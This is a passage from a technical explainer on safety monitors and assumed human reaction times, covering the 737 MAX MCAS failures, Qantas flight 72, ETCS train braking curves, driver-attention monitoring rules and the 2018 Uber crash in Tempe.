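Its captain began to trim back about 12 seconds after the start of the first push, which lasted 9 seconds. This was three times the typical reaction time Boeing assumed. He corrected the first push only partly and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when the crew discussed and used the cutout switches.

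Cutting off the stabiliser motor stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric trim switches. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up, and at high speed, air loads can make the stabiliser's hand wheel very hard to turn. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor was probably no longer cut off. Five seconds later, another automatic command pushed the nose down, and the aircraft pitched into a dive.

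Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a single probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB objected that the report should have included the crew's handling of the event as a causal factor, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*.

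The safety assessment was unsound even if, as the NTSB objected, better crew actions might have saved the aircraft. Boeing had used the actions it expected from pilots to justify the hazard class, so the assessment had to hold for the crews that airlines actually employ. In 2019 the NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights had not matched Boeing's assumptions, and that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots.

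The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked for the MAX and other airliners to be reassessed, taking into account every warning likely to accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop tools for validating assumed pilot responses, and write those tools into its rules. For systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, it recommended design standards and then a requirement to install the systems.

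### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing's three main changes to MCAS deal with different parts of the accident sequence.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted | One faulty sensor triggers MCAS |
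| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high | Repeated pushes overcome the pilots' corrections |
| MCAS can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling the column | The aircraft becomes too nose-down for the crew to hold it level |

The comparison alone would have switched MCAS off on all three flights, where the sensors differed by about 20 or 59 degrees. The other two changes still matter if both sensors fail in the same way. For example, ice could block both at similar angles, and the comparison would not detect the fault. MCAS could then push the nose down only once, and the pilots could hold the aircraft with the column while they worked out what had happened.

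Switching MCAS off is a reasonable response because the aircraft flies safely without it in normal conditions. Auto GCAS also switches off when a supporting system fails. If losing a monitor would be dangerous, it would need a third sensor or some other way to tell which of two conflicting readings was correct.

The FAA also required simulator training in MCAS failures, and Boeing fixed the alert that tells pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, so that it works on every MAX. These changes help pilots respond to a failure, while the changes to MCAS make the outcome depend less on their response.

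### Qantas flight 72

A false activation had already injured more than a hundred people on an aircraft with much more redundancy. On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were hurt, many of whom were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

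The aircraft pitched down again a few minutes later, as the ATSB (2009) described in an interim report. It lost about 650 feet in the first upset and 400 feet in the second. The pilots recovered quickly both times and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The A330's computers did compare the three units. When one value suddenly departed from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This removed nearly all brief errors, but the computers could accept a second spike as valid if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. They then calculated that the aircraft was close to stalling and lowered the nose.

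This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, according to the ATSB findings quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one event in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another pitch-down. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that investigators never found out what made the air data unit produce the spikes, so the fix prevents the dangerous response but not the spikes themselves. Testing every possible cause would have been much harder than making the algorithm reject the pattern.

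The Qantas crew also had a far easier recovery than the crews of the MAX. Each false command moved the elevators, the smaller hinged surfaces on the tail, and lasted less than 2 seconds. Once it ended, the captain could raise the nose with his sidestick, and the aircraft was seven miles up. MCAS moved the whole stabiliser and left it there, so the effect outlasted the command. It also acted within minutes of take-off.

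The human model also differed, because the passengers were hurt before any pilot could have intervened, and the upset would have caused harm whatever reaction time was assumed. The pilots' recovery prevented further harm, but Airbus had to change the software to keep it from issuing the false command.

### New law, older system rules

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required the FAA to integrate human factors more closely into certification and extended safety assessment requirements. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about new airliner designs to the FAA, whose *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* implements this provision of the Act.

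The act is now affecting new aircraft. When the FAA (2026) approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, in August, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was approved after nearly 1,000 test flights and is the first airliner certified under the act's full requirements.

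The MAX 10's enhanced angle-of-attack system adds an estimate calculated from other measurements, which gives the aircraft a way to identify which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. Pilots can also silence false stall and overspeed warnings, whereas the column shaker on the earlier Lion Air flight continued until landing. New 737s must have both features from October 2027, and the FAA (2025) set out how it will enforce the October 2029 deadline for MAX aircraft already in service. Until then, some will fly with only the 2020 changes.

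The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety deals mainly with latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur, and was not a response to MCAS. An unnoticed fault can leave an aircraft one further failure away from disaster, so manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such combinations. The rule also makes safety criteria more consistent across systems that used to be separate, which is relevant to functions like MCAS that link sensors, computers and flight controls.

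However, the rule's technical basis dates from 2010 or earlier, and none of the four NTSB recommendations that the FAA lists as addressed comes from the 2019 report. The closest one, from 2014, concerns new technology and is for manufacturers to identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments. The rule's guidance covers this, but a requirement to justify an assumption is useful only if manufacturers have a sound way to test it.

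### How long pilots really take

The FAA has known about that gap since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, still found no valid method or data source for reliably predicting how pilots would behave in actual operations.

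They did find measurements for several situations. Three of the times below concern collision avoidance alerts, which tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft:

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance instruction after 40 seconds of warning | Less than 2 seconds |
| Collision avoidance instruction in an earlier simulator study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| Expected response to a collision avoidance instruction in an FAA manual | Within 5 seconds |
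| Alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly levels the aircraft during a descent | 18 seconds on average |

The allowance of 8 to 11 seconds comes from simulator studies of the early 1980s, decades before Boeing designed the MAX. Pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to notice the message, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to begin doing it. Deciding took most of that time, and the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews had several conflicting warnings to interpret.

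The average of 18 seconds overstates how well the pilots performed, because it includes only the seven of the study's 16 pilots who understood the problem and responded correctly. Any safety assessment that used it would leave out the other nine. With clearer cues, all the pilots responded appropriately and did so faster.

Cardosi and colleagues also regard simulator performance as a best case, because fatigue, workload and training vary more in service. When investigators simulated the 2009 Hudson River landing, they allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognise the loss of thrust and choose a course of action. They cited no data for the figure, but the contrast with 4 seconds shows how much an assumed time can depend on the situation.

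The FAA's evaluations of training and pilot qualifications usually involve only two or three crews from outside the agency. Even if three crews all respond in time, the failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would take about 300 crews with no failures.

The choice of pilots matters as well as their number. Experts diagnose problems differently from other pilots, so professional test pilots are poor predictors of how airline crews will respond. The 2020 act requires evaluations to include airline pilots with different levels of experience, including some from foreign airlines. FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed airline pilots but had reservations about the foreign ones, because the FAA does not control their training and could not easily interpret a failure. This is a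 difficulty for a small test, but both MAX accidents involved foreign airlines. Leaving such pilots out would make the results easier to interpret but less relevant to many of the pilots who fly the aircraft.

Industry groups have started to write more detailed methods. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the MAX recommendations in a report that covers crew assumptions and response times (GAMA, 2023). It then published a method for predicting crew errors in December 2024 and added guidance on choosing test pilots a year later, in *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*. According to FlightGlobal, European regulators have proposed a structured way to validate assumed crew behaviour, including how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure. The standards body EUROCAE has been drafting guidance on the same subject, with a target date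 of June 2026 (EUROCAE, *WG-63 SG-2*).

Data from aircraft in service could correct assumptions that tests get wrong. Cardosi and colleagues recommend exploring ways to collect anonymous data on pilot performance after a design has been approved. The European regulator EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* already describes how manufacturers should analyse incidents that involve human actions. The Lion Air flight before the accident was such an incident. Its captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts after landing, but the defect entry was incomplete, and the aircraft took off again with the faulty sensor.

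## Automatic train protection and the driver's braking curve

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a runtime monitor that applies a train's brakes if the driver does not slow down in time. Like Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX, its specification assumes a human reaction time, in this case four seconds. But here the monitor is the backup controller, so if the driver takes longer than four seconds, the brakes come on automatically and the train should still stop where it has to.

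Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a high-speed train takes several kilometres to stop, much further than its driver can see. Older railways place a warning signal at a fixed braking distance before each stop signal, so trains with weaker brakes have to run more slowly. ETCS instead calculates a braking point for each train and shows it on a display in the cab.

### Movement authority and position

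A movement authority is permission to travel as far as a particular point. Trackside equipment sends it to the train, along with speed limits and slopes, by radio or through balises (transponders between the rails). The on-board computer compares the train's speed and position with these limits. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), a specification from the signalling industry, restricts the system's task to enforcing safe limits "to the extent advised to ETCS", so the system cannot enforce a speed limit that nobody has entered.

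The computer measures how far the train has travelled since the last balise, and the possible error grows with the distance. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) gives the standard allowance as 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance. That is 55 metres after 1 kilometre and 130 metres after 2.5 kilometres, the widest balise spacing UNISIG assumes. For the emergency brake, the computer assumes the train's front is as far forward as the error allows, so a larger error means earlier braking.

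### Working backwards from the stopping point

If a train can brake at rate a, its highest safe speed at distance d from the point where it must stop is √(2ad). This is the formula from the wall example with a different braking rate, and the curve it gives is the edge of the safe set. With a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 135 km/h at 1,000 metres, 95 km/h at 500 metres and 43 km/h at 100 metres.

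A train at 160 km/h covers 44.4 metres per second and needs about 1,410 metres to stop at a deceleration of 0.7 m/s². Allowing the driver four seconds to react adds 178 metres, for a total of about 1,590 metres. Air brakes also take time to build up force. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) uses 3.5 seconds for a three-coach passenger train, which adds another 156 metres. It also allows nine seconds between the first prompt to brake and the point where the permitted speed starts to fall.

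| Distance before the stopping point | What happens at 160 km/h |
|---|---|
| About 2,140 m | Indication: the display prompts the driver to brake |
| About 1,740 m | The permitted speed starts to fall below 160 km/h |
| About 1,660 m | An audible warning sounds if the train is still going too fast |
| About 1,570 m | The computer commands the emergency brake |
| About 1,410 m | The brakes must be fully effective |

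On some trains, the computer commands the service brake, which drivers use for ordinary stops, before the emergency brake, because frequent emergency braking can damage the train and the track. The table also ignores measurement errors. If the speedometer could read 3 per cent low, the emergency brake would have to come on about 90 metres earlier.

The driver times of four and nine seconds come from version 3.6.0 of the ETCS specification, but the European Railway Agency now lists version 4.0.0 as mandatory. The agency's calculation tool follows version 4.0.0, and the sample output in its handbook is consistent with both times. At 160 km/h, the permitted-speed and service-brake limits are 178 metres, or four seconds of travel, apart, with the warning halfway between them. The indication comes 381 metres before the permitted-speed limit, which matches nine seconds once the 5 per cent position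 allowance is applied. But the handbook does not date this output, so it may come from an earlier version of the tool.

Nine seconds is too short for many freight trains because their service brakes build up force slowly. In the agency's examples, two freight trains get 15.3 and 19.7 seconds. The second train is 600 metres long and, travelling at only 100 km/h, receives its indication 2,189 metres before the stopping point.

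### When the driver is slower than expected

If the driver in the table reacts six seconds after the permitted speed starts to fall, the emergency brake has already been on for two seconds, and the train stops in time. The stop is uncomfortable for the passengers and may delay the train behind.

The four seconds mainly limit false activations. Allowing seven seconds would reduce them further, but every train at 160 km/h would have to start slowing 133 metres earlier.

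Because the computer may place the train further forward than it really is, strict supervision could stop it short of a platform or signal. ETCS can therefore allow a low release speed near the end of the authority, where the driver is responsible for stopping at the right place. In the agency's sample output, the release speed is 30 km/h and the emergency braking curve ends 150 metres beyond the point where the driver should stop. A train that passes that point at 30 km/h and brakes at 0.7 m/s², with 3.5 seconds of build-up, would stop within about 80 metres, inside the 150-metre limit.

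### How much deceleration the brakes can guarantee

ETCS relies on the train's own brakes, so its protection depends on the train slowing down at least as quickly as the curve assumes. Engineers start with the deceleration of a train whose brakes all work normally. They multiply this by one factor for brake faults and variation in braking performance on dry rails, and by another for wet rails. The infrastructure manager, which runs the track, chooses how much confidence the first factor must provide and how fully to apply the second.

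| Assumption | Deceleration | Braking distance from 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All emergency brakes work normally | 1.30 m/s² | 760 m |
| Brake variation as well (× 0.73) | 0.95 m/s² | 1,040 m |
| Wet rails as well (× 0.9) | 0.85 m/s² | 1,160 m |
| A 1 per cent downhill slope as well (− 0.1) | 0.75 m/s² | 1,310 m |

These rounded values are based on the three-coach train in the European Railway Agency's introduction. Its first factor corresponds to 99.999999 per cent confidence, meaning that at most one emergency stop in 100 million on dry rails should be weaker than assumed. Engineers can estimate the factor by simulating many combinations of worn pads and failed parts. Trains with many independent brakes get a better factor, because losing one brake of twelve reduces braking less than losing one of three.

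The confidence figure does not cover wet rails, because the physics of braking on them is very hard to model. The wet factor comes from field tests on rails with a reference level of reduced grip. An infrastructure manager whose rails offer more grip can halve the reduction, which raises the factor from 0.9 to 0.95 and shortens the last distance in the table by about 80 metres. On rails more slippery than the reference, even a correct brake command may come too late.

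The extra distance also reduces the number of trains a line can carry. A following train runs undisturbed only if its movement authority is extended before it reaches its indication point, so an earlier indication means a larger gap between trains. For the three-coach train, the agency calculates an indication distance of 2,107 metres when engineers have stored its braking data in advance. The distance is 2,464 metres if the computer estimates the train's braking from its braked weight percentage, a standard measure of brake power. At 160 km/h, the train takes about 8 seconds to cover the extra 357 metres. Adding 8 seconds to a 90-second interval between trains would reduce the theoretical maximum from 40 trains an hour to about 37.

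Locomotives that pull different coaches or wagons usually need the second method, and the driver or other staff enter the percentage before departure. An entry error can cause both the driver and the monitor to brake too late, because the display and the brake command use the same data. Suppose the curve assumes 0.7 m/s² but the train can manage only 0.55. If emergency braking begins exactly on the curve at 160 km/h, the train reaches the intended stopping point at about 74 km/h and travels another 385 metres. UNISIG therefore requires a data entry process whose quality matches the required level of safety.

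### Driving software within the same limits

Automatic train operation (ATO) can accelerate the train, keep it to the timetable and stop it accurately at platforms in place of the driver. The European Railway Agency's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* describes these tasks as "non-safety functions", because ETCS still supervises speed and distance. ATO controls traction and braking but does not command the emergency brake.

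This is the Simplex arrangement applied to a railway. If the software accelerates towards a red signal, the emergency brake comes on at the same point as it would for a human driver. Engineers can therefore change the software to improve timekeeping or energy use, or replace it with a learned driving program, without proving the braking curve again.

The same argument does not cover obstacle detection. ETCS can stop a train before the end of its authority, but it does not react to a fallen tree or a person on the track unless another system reports the danger. In the semi-automatic mode that the handbook describes, a driver remains in the cab. An AI that took over the driver's lookout task would need its own evidence that it detects obstacles reliably and early enough. A camera with a range of 500 metres cannot prevent a collision at 160 km/h if the train needs 1,410 metres to stop.

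Rules for testing ATO are becoming more specific. Since 5 May 2026, the EU's technical rules for train control have included reference documents for testing ETCS and ATO, according to the European Railway Agency's *Amendment to the CCS TSI Enters into Force* (2026).

### One dangerous failure in a billion hours

UNISIG sets a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous failure. On-board ETCS equipment may let a train exceed a known safe speed or distance at most once in a billion hours. A separate limit of the same size applies to the trackside equipment a train passes in a typical hour. If the 8,730 vehicles in the EU with ETCS at the end of 2024 each ran 4,000 hours a year, equipment that just met the on-board limit would fail dangerously about once every 29 years across the fleet.

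This figure covers failures of the control equipment and not every way a train can crash. It excludes weak brakes, and it excludes mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS is not designed to prevent. Where a driver might notice an ETCS fault and limit the harm, UNISIG's analysis uses explicit error rates:

| What the driver has to do | Assumed probability of failure |
|---|---|
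| Carry out a trained action in a simple situation | 0.001 |
| Notice that ETCS is behaving in an obviously wrong way | 0.01 |
| Notice a fault that is less obvious but clear to an attentive driver | 0.1 |
| Act in a complex or pressing situation that training does not cover | 0.2 to 0.9 |

UNISIG describes these numbers as a compromise between national views, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of drivers. But the scale allows for people performing badly in confusing situations, which Boeing's assessment did not. The MAX crews' situation would belong near the bottom of this table.

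Tests alone cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so approval also depends on how engineers developed the equipment. European railways grade design assurance by four safety integrity levels, and ETCS must meet the highest, SIL 4. The requirements are set by CENELEC, a European standards body. EN 50126 covers reliability and safety management, EN 50128 software, EN 50129 safety-related electronics, and EN 50159 communication. Each supplier must show how its design controls a long list of hazardous events, such as underestimating the train's speed or accepting a wrong movement authority.

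A railway that installs approved equipment still has to examine its own line and operating rules. This matters for ETCS because UNISIG's hazard rates are based on particular conditions, including how often trains enter less protected modes and how quickly staff replace failed balises. For significant changes, the EU's common safety method (Regulation 402/2013) lets a railway justify a risk by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body then checks the work.

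US rules for positive train control, the counterpart to ETCS, focus more on what the system must do. A 2008 law required many main lines to have systems that prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through a switch in the wrong position. Railroads submit a safety plan to the Federal Railroad Administration, which certifies the system and can require an independent third-party assessment. Europe emphasizes a common specification more, because trains from one country have to work with trackside equipment in another.

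### Santiago de Compostela

These requirements protect a train only while the system is supervising it, and ETCS supervises less in some modes. In "staff responsible" mode, it enforces a maximum speed and distance, but the driver moves the train on their own responsibility, according to the European Railway Agency's *Staff responsible (SR)*. In "limited supervision", drivers must still obey trackside signals and any speed limits lower than the one on the display, according to the agency's *Limited Supervision (LS)*.

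On 24 July 2013 a passenger train from Madrid derailed on a curve just outside Santiago de Compostela, Spain, killing about 80 people. The train was travelling at about 179 km/h, and the speed limit on the curve was 80 km/h. Sideways acceleration increases with the square of speed, so it was about five times what it would have been at the limit. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor and had lost track of where he was.

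ETCS coverage on the high-speed line ended a few kilometres before the curve. The operator had also switched off the on-board ETCS on this type of train after reliability problems. The train was running under ASFA, an older Spanish system that guarded against passing red signals. ASFA did not enforce the speed limit at this curve, so preventing a derailment depended on the driver remembering to brake.

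A train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,850 metres to slow from 200 km/h to 80 km/h. A supervised braking curve ending at the bend would have triggered the emergency brake about that far before it, even with the driver on the phone. Switching on the existing on-board equipment may not have been enough, since its supervision would have ended before the bend. The change to ASFA might at least have alerted the driver.

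UNISIG's error rates show why a railway should not rely on a driver's memory for such a task. If 20 trains a day approached a curve like this and drivers failed to brake once in 1,000 times, there would be about seven failures a year. Drivers must fail much less often than that, or such derailments would be common. But a single failure can kill dozens of people, and an automatic brake can slow the train even when a phone call has distracted the driver.

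### How much of Europe has ETCS

According to the European Railway Agency's *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026), ETCS covered about 12,400 kilometres, or 10 per cent, of the EU's main transport network at the end of 2024, and 19 per cent of the EU's rail fleet had it on board. Many other lines have older national protection systems, but these vary widely, and some intervene only after a train has passed a red signal.

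The ETCS rollout is well behind the EU's targets. According to Trackopedia's *ERTMS coordinator sees rollout far behind TEN-T targets*, 17 per cent of the core network had ETCS, and current plans would meet only about half of its 2030 target. Schmidt (2026), in *ERA ERTMS Conference Opening*, gives that target as 50,000 kilometres, followed by more than 100,000 kilometres across the wider network by 2050. Until then, many trains will cross between ETCS and older systems, and each railway will have to check that no dangerous curve or signal lies in a gap between the systems.

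## Driver assistance and the monitoring of the driver's attention

On a train with ETCS, the driver controls the train and a computer checks the driver. In many new cars, by contrast, software steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches for its mistakes and serves as the fallback. A runtime monitor tracks the driver's attention to help keep the driver ready to take over.

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person can do something else until the car signals them to take over. A monitor therefore has to check whether the driver is watching the road now at level 2, and whether the person could start driving within several seconds at level 3.

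### What the sensors measure

A steering-torque sensor measures the twisting force on the steering column. A hand on the wheel usually adds a small, irregular force, which the software takes as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel and therefore paying attention. Both inferences can be wrong. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may produce too little force and get a needless warning, while a weight hung on the wheel can produce enough force without a hand. A driver can also hold the wheel properly while reading a phone. Tesla's monitoring measured hands on the wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023).

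A camera pointed at the driver's face provides more direct evidence of attention. Software locates the head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and checks whether that direction is relevant to driving. Sunglasses or glare can hide the eyes, and head direction is only a rough substitute for gaze. Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not establish whether a driver who is looking at the road is taking in what is there.

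The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that the EU and many other countries apply. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers level 2 cars, states that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The monitor instead detects physical signs of disengagement, and regulators have to decide how long those signs may last before the car reacts. Drivers look away for many ordinary reasons, so a limit of one second would produce constant false activations. With a limit of five seconds, a car at 130 km/h would travel 180 metres before reacting.

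### When the driver must keep watching

Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and it counts looking at the instrument panel as looking away. Its original version sets the following limits for a driver who looks away and does not look back:

| Time since the driver looked away | Latest permitted response | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
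|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road | 180 m |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take over the steering immediately | 470 m |
| 18 seconds | The car begins to bring itself to a stop | 650 m |

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It must strengthen the request within another 10 seconds and begin to stop within 10 seconds after that.

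Manufacturers can use shorter times, and they must have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for a few seconds. A glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count. If inattention causes the car to begin an automatic stop more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the drive.

This schedule does not protect against a hazard that arrives before the first warning. A driver who looks down for 4 seconds at 130 km/h travels 144 metres without an alert, and during that time is not watching for a stationary vehicle that the software fails to detect.

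Regulation 171 therefore also limits how the car drives, so that an attentive person can correct it. Overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system may not switch it off. Designers must allow for the driver's reaction time "as relevant to the situation", but the regulation sets no figure, so the approval authority has to judge the manufacturer's. This kind of judgement went wrong with Boeing's assumptions about its pilots.

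### When the car drives until it asks for help

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car may drive itself at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. While active, the system must handle every situation, including its own failures.

The monitor checks that the person is in the seat, belted and available. It counts the person as available if it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it detects fewer, the car gives a warning, and if the person does not respond within 15 seconds, the car signals the person to take over driving. The car also signals the person to take over if they unbuckle the belt or leave the seat for more than a second.

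This request is called a transition demand. It begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film or game on the car's own screen stops. Within 4 seconds, the car has to strengthen the demand and add a vibration or a similar physical cue. The car keeps driving during this time, but if nobody takes over, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop, out of the way of traffic if possible. The manoeuvre may not begin until 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car has a severe fault.

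Regulation 171 sets ten seconds as a maximum, because a driver who should be watching has already ignored a strong warning. The same period is a minimum in Regulation 157, because the person was allowed to look elsewhere and needs time to work out what is happening.

During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds after it demands that the driver take over, and another 163 while braking to a stop. It has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before its permitted stretch of motorway ends, so that it can stop in time if the driver never responds. If it detects a blocked lane only 200 metres ahead, there is no time for a handover, and the car has to brake by itself.

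Regulation 157 also lets the car check the person's commands. The person can always override the system, but the car may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. The car therefore acts as an ordinary safety filter when, for example, someone wakes up, grabs the wheel and swerves towards a lorry.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 157 uses a simulated "competent and careful" human driver to decide which crashes a level 3 car must avoid. If this driver could have prevented the collision, the car should have prevented it too.

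One version of the model allows 0.4 seconds for recognising a risk and a further 0.75 seconds before braking starts. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². The 0.4 seconds begin when the danger becomes noticeable, for example when a car in the next lane has drifted more than 37.5 centimetres from its usual line.

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Total distance to stop |
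|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 19 m | 42 m |
| 100 km/h | 32 m | 91 m |
| 130 km/h | 42 m | 138 m |

Suppose an automated car is following another car, both at 100 km/h, when the car in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. If the stationary vehicle is 95 metres away when the danger becomes noticeable, the simulated driver can stop in time, so the automated car should too. If it is 85 metres away, the crash counts under the regulation as unpreventable by human standards, although automated cars are still expected to avoid some of these crashes.

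The figures are a standard for the software. They describe someone who is already driving and watching the road, so a person who has just put down a book could not realistically be expected to meet them.

### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Take-over time averaged about 2.7 seconds across the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task, and when the request to take over was only visual. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

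The last result is a reason to be careful with the average take-over time. People in an experiment expect something to happen, while a commuter may go months without an urgent request to take over. Zhang and colleagues also found that take-over times vary more in conditions where the average is longer, so the slowest drivers are further behind than the averages suggest.

Some drivers can miss a 10-second take-over limit even when the average take-over time is well below it. Suppose, for illustration, that take-over times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 take-over in 370 would then last more than 10 seconds. If an absorbing task raised the average to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 3, about 1 in 16 would, and the car would have to stop itself in those cases.

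Take-over time is also a poor measure of how well the person drives afterward. Researchers usually stop measuring when the person touches the controls or begins to steer or brake. A person can do that within 2 seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is alongside. Urgency makes this worse, because people respond faster when they have less time to look around. A better measure would include whether the person chose the right action and how close they came to hitting something.

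### Why watching is harder than driving

At level 2, the driver may get no request to take over. The driver has to notice the software's mistake, which requires close attention to a task in which almost nothing happens.

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to supervise the automation and deal with whatever the designers could not automate. The operators also lose skill through lack of practice, although they need to be unusually skilful when something goes wrong.

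A second effect is automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites studies that found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial work, and concludes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses 1 per cent of these mistakes, leaving one uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres. Engineers then improve the software until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 kilometres, but the driver relaxes and misses 20 per cent. Uncorrected mistakes now occur every 50,000 kilometres, twice as often as before. With further improvement the software would become safe enough to need no supervisor, but the intermediate versions may be more dangerous than the cruder ones they replaced.

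### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with automated driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reconstructs the crash from the car's data:

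| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | 45 mph | The classification changes between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
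| 0.2 seconds | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | The operator takes hold of the steering |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not predict where she was going. It discarded the record of her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

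Uber's engineers had the software temporarily suppress hard braking because they worried that it would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not signal to the operator that it was waiting. If the crash had become unavoidable by the end of that second, the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

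A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the car had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear. This assumes that the software neither waited one second before braking nor limited how quickly braking could build up. If only the wait had been removed, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

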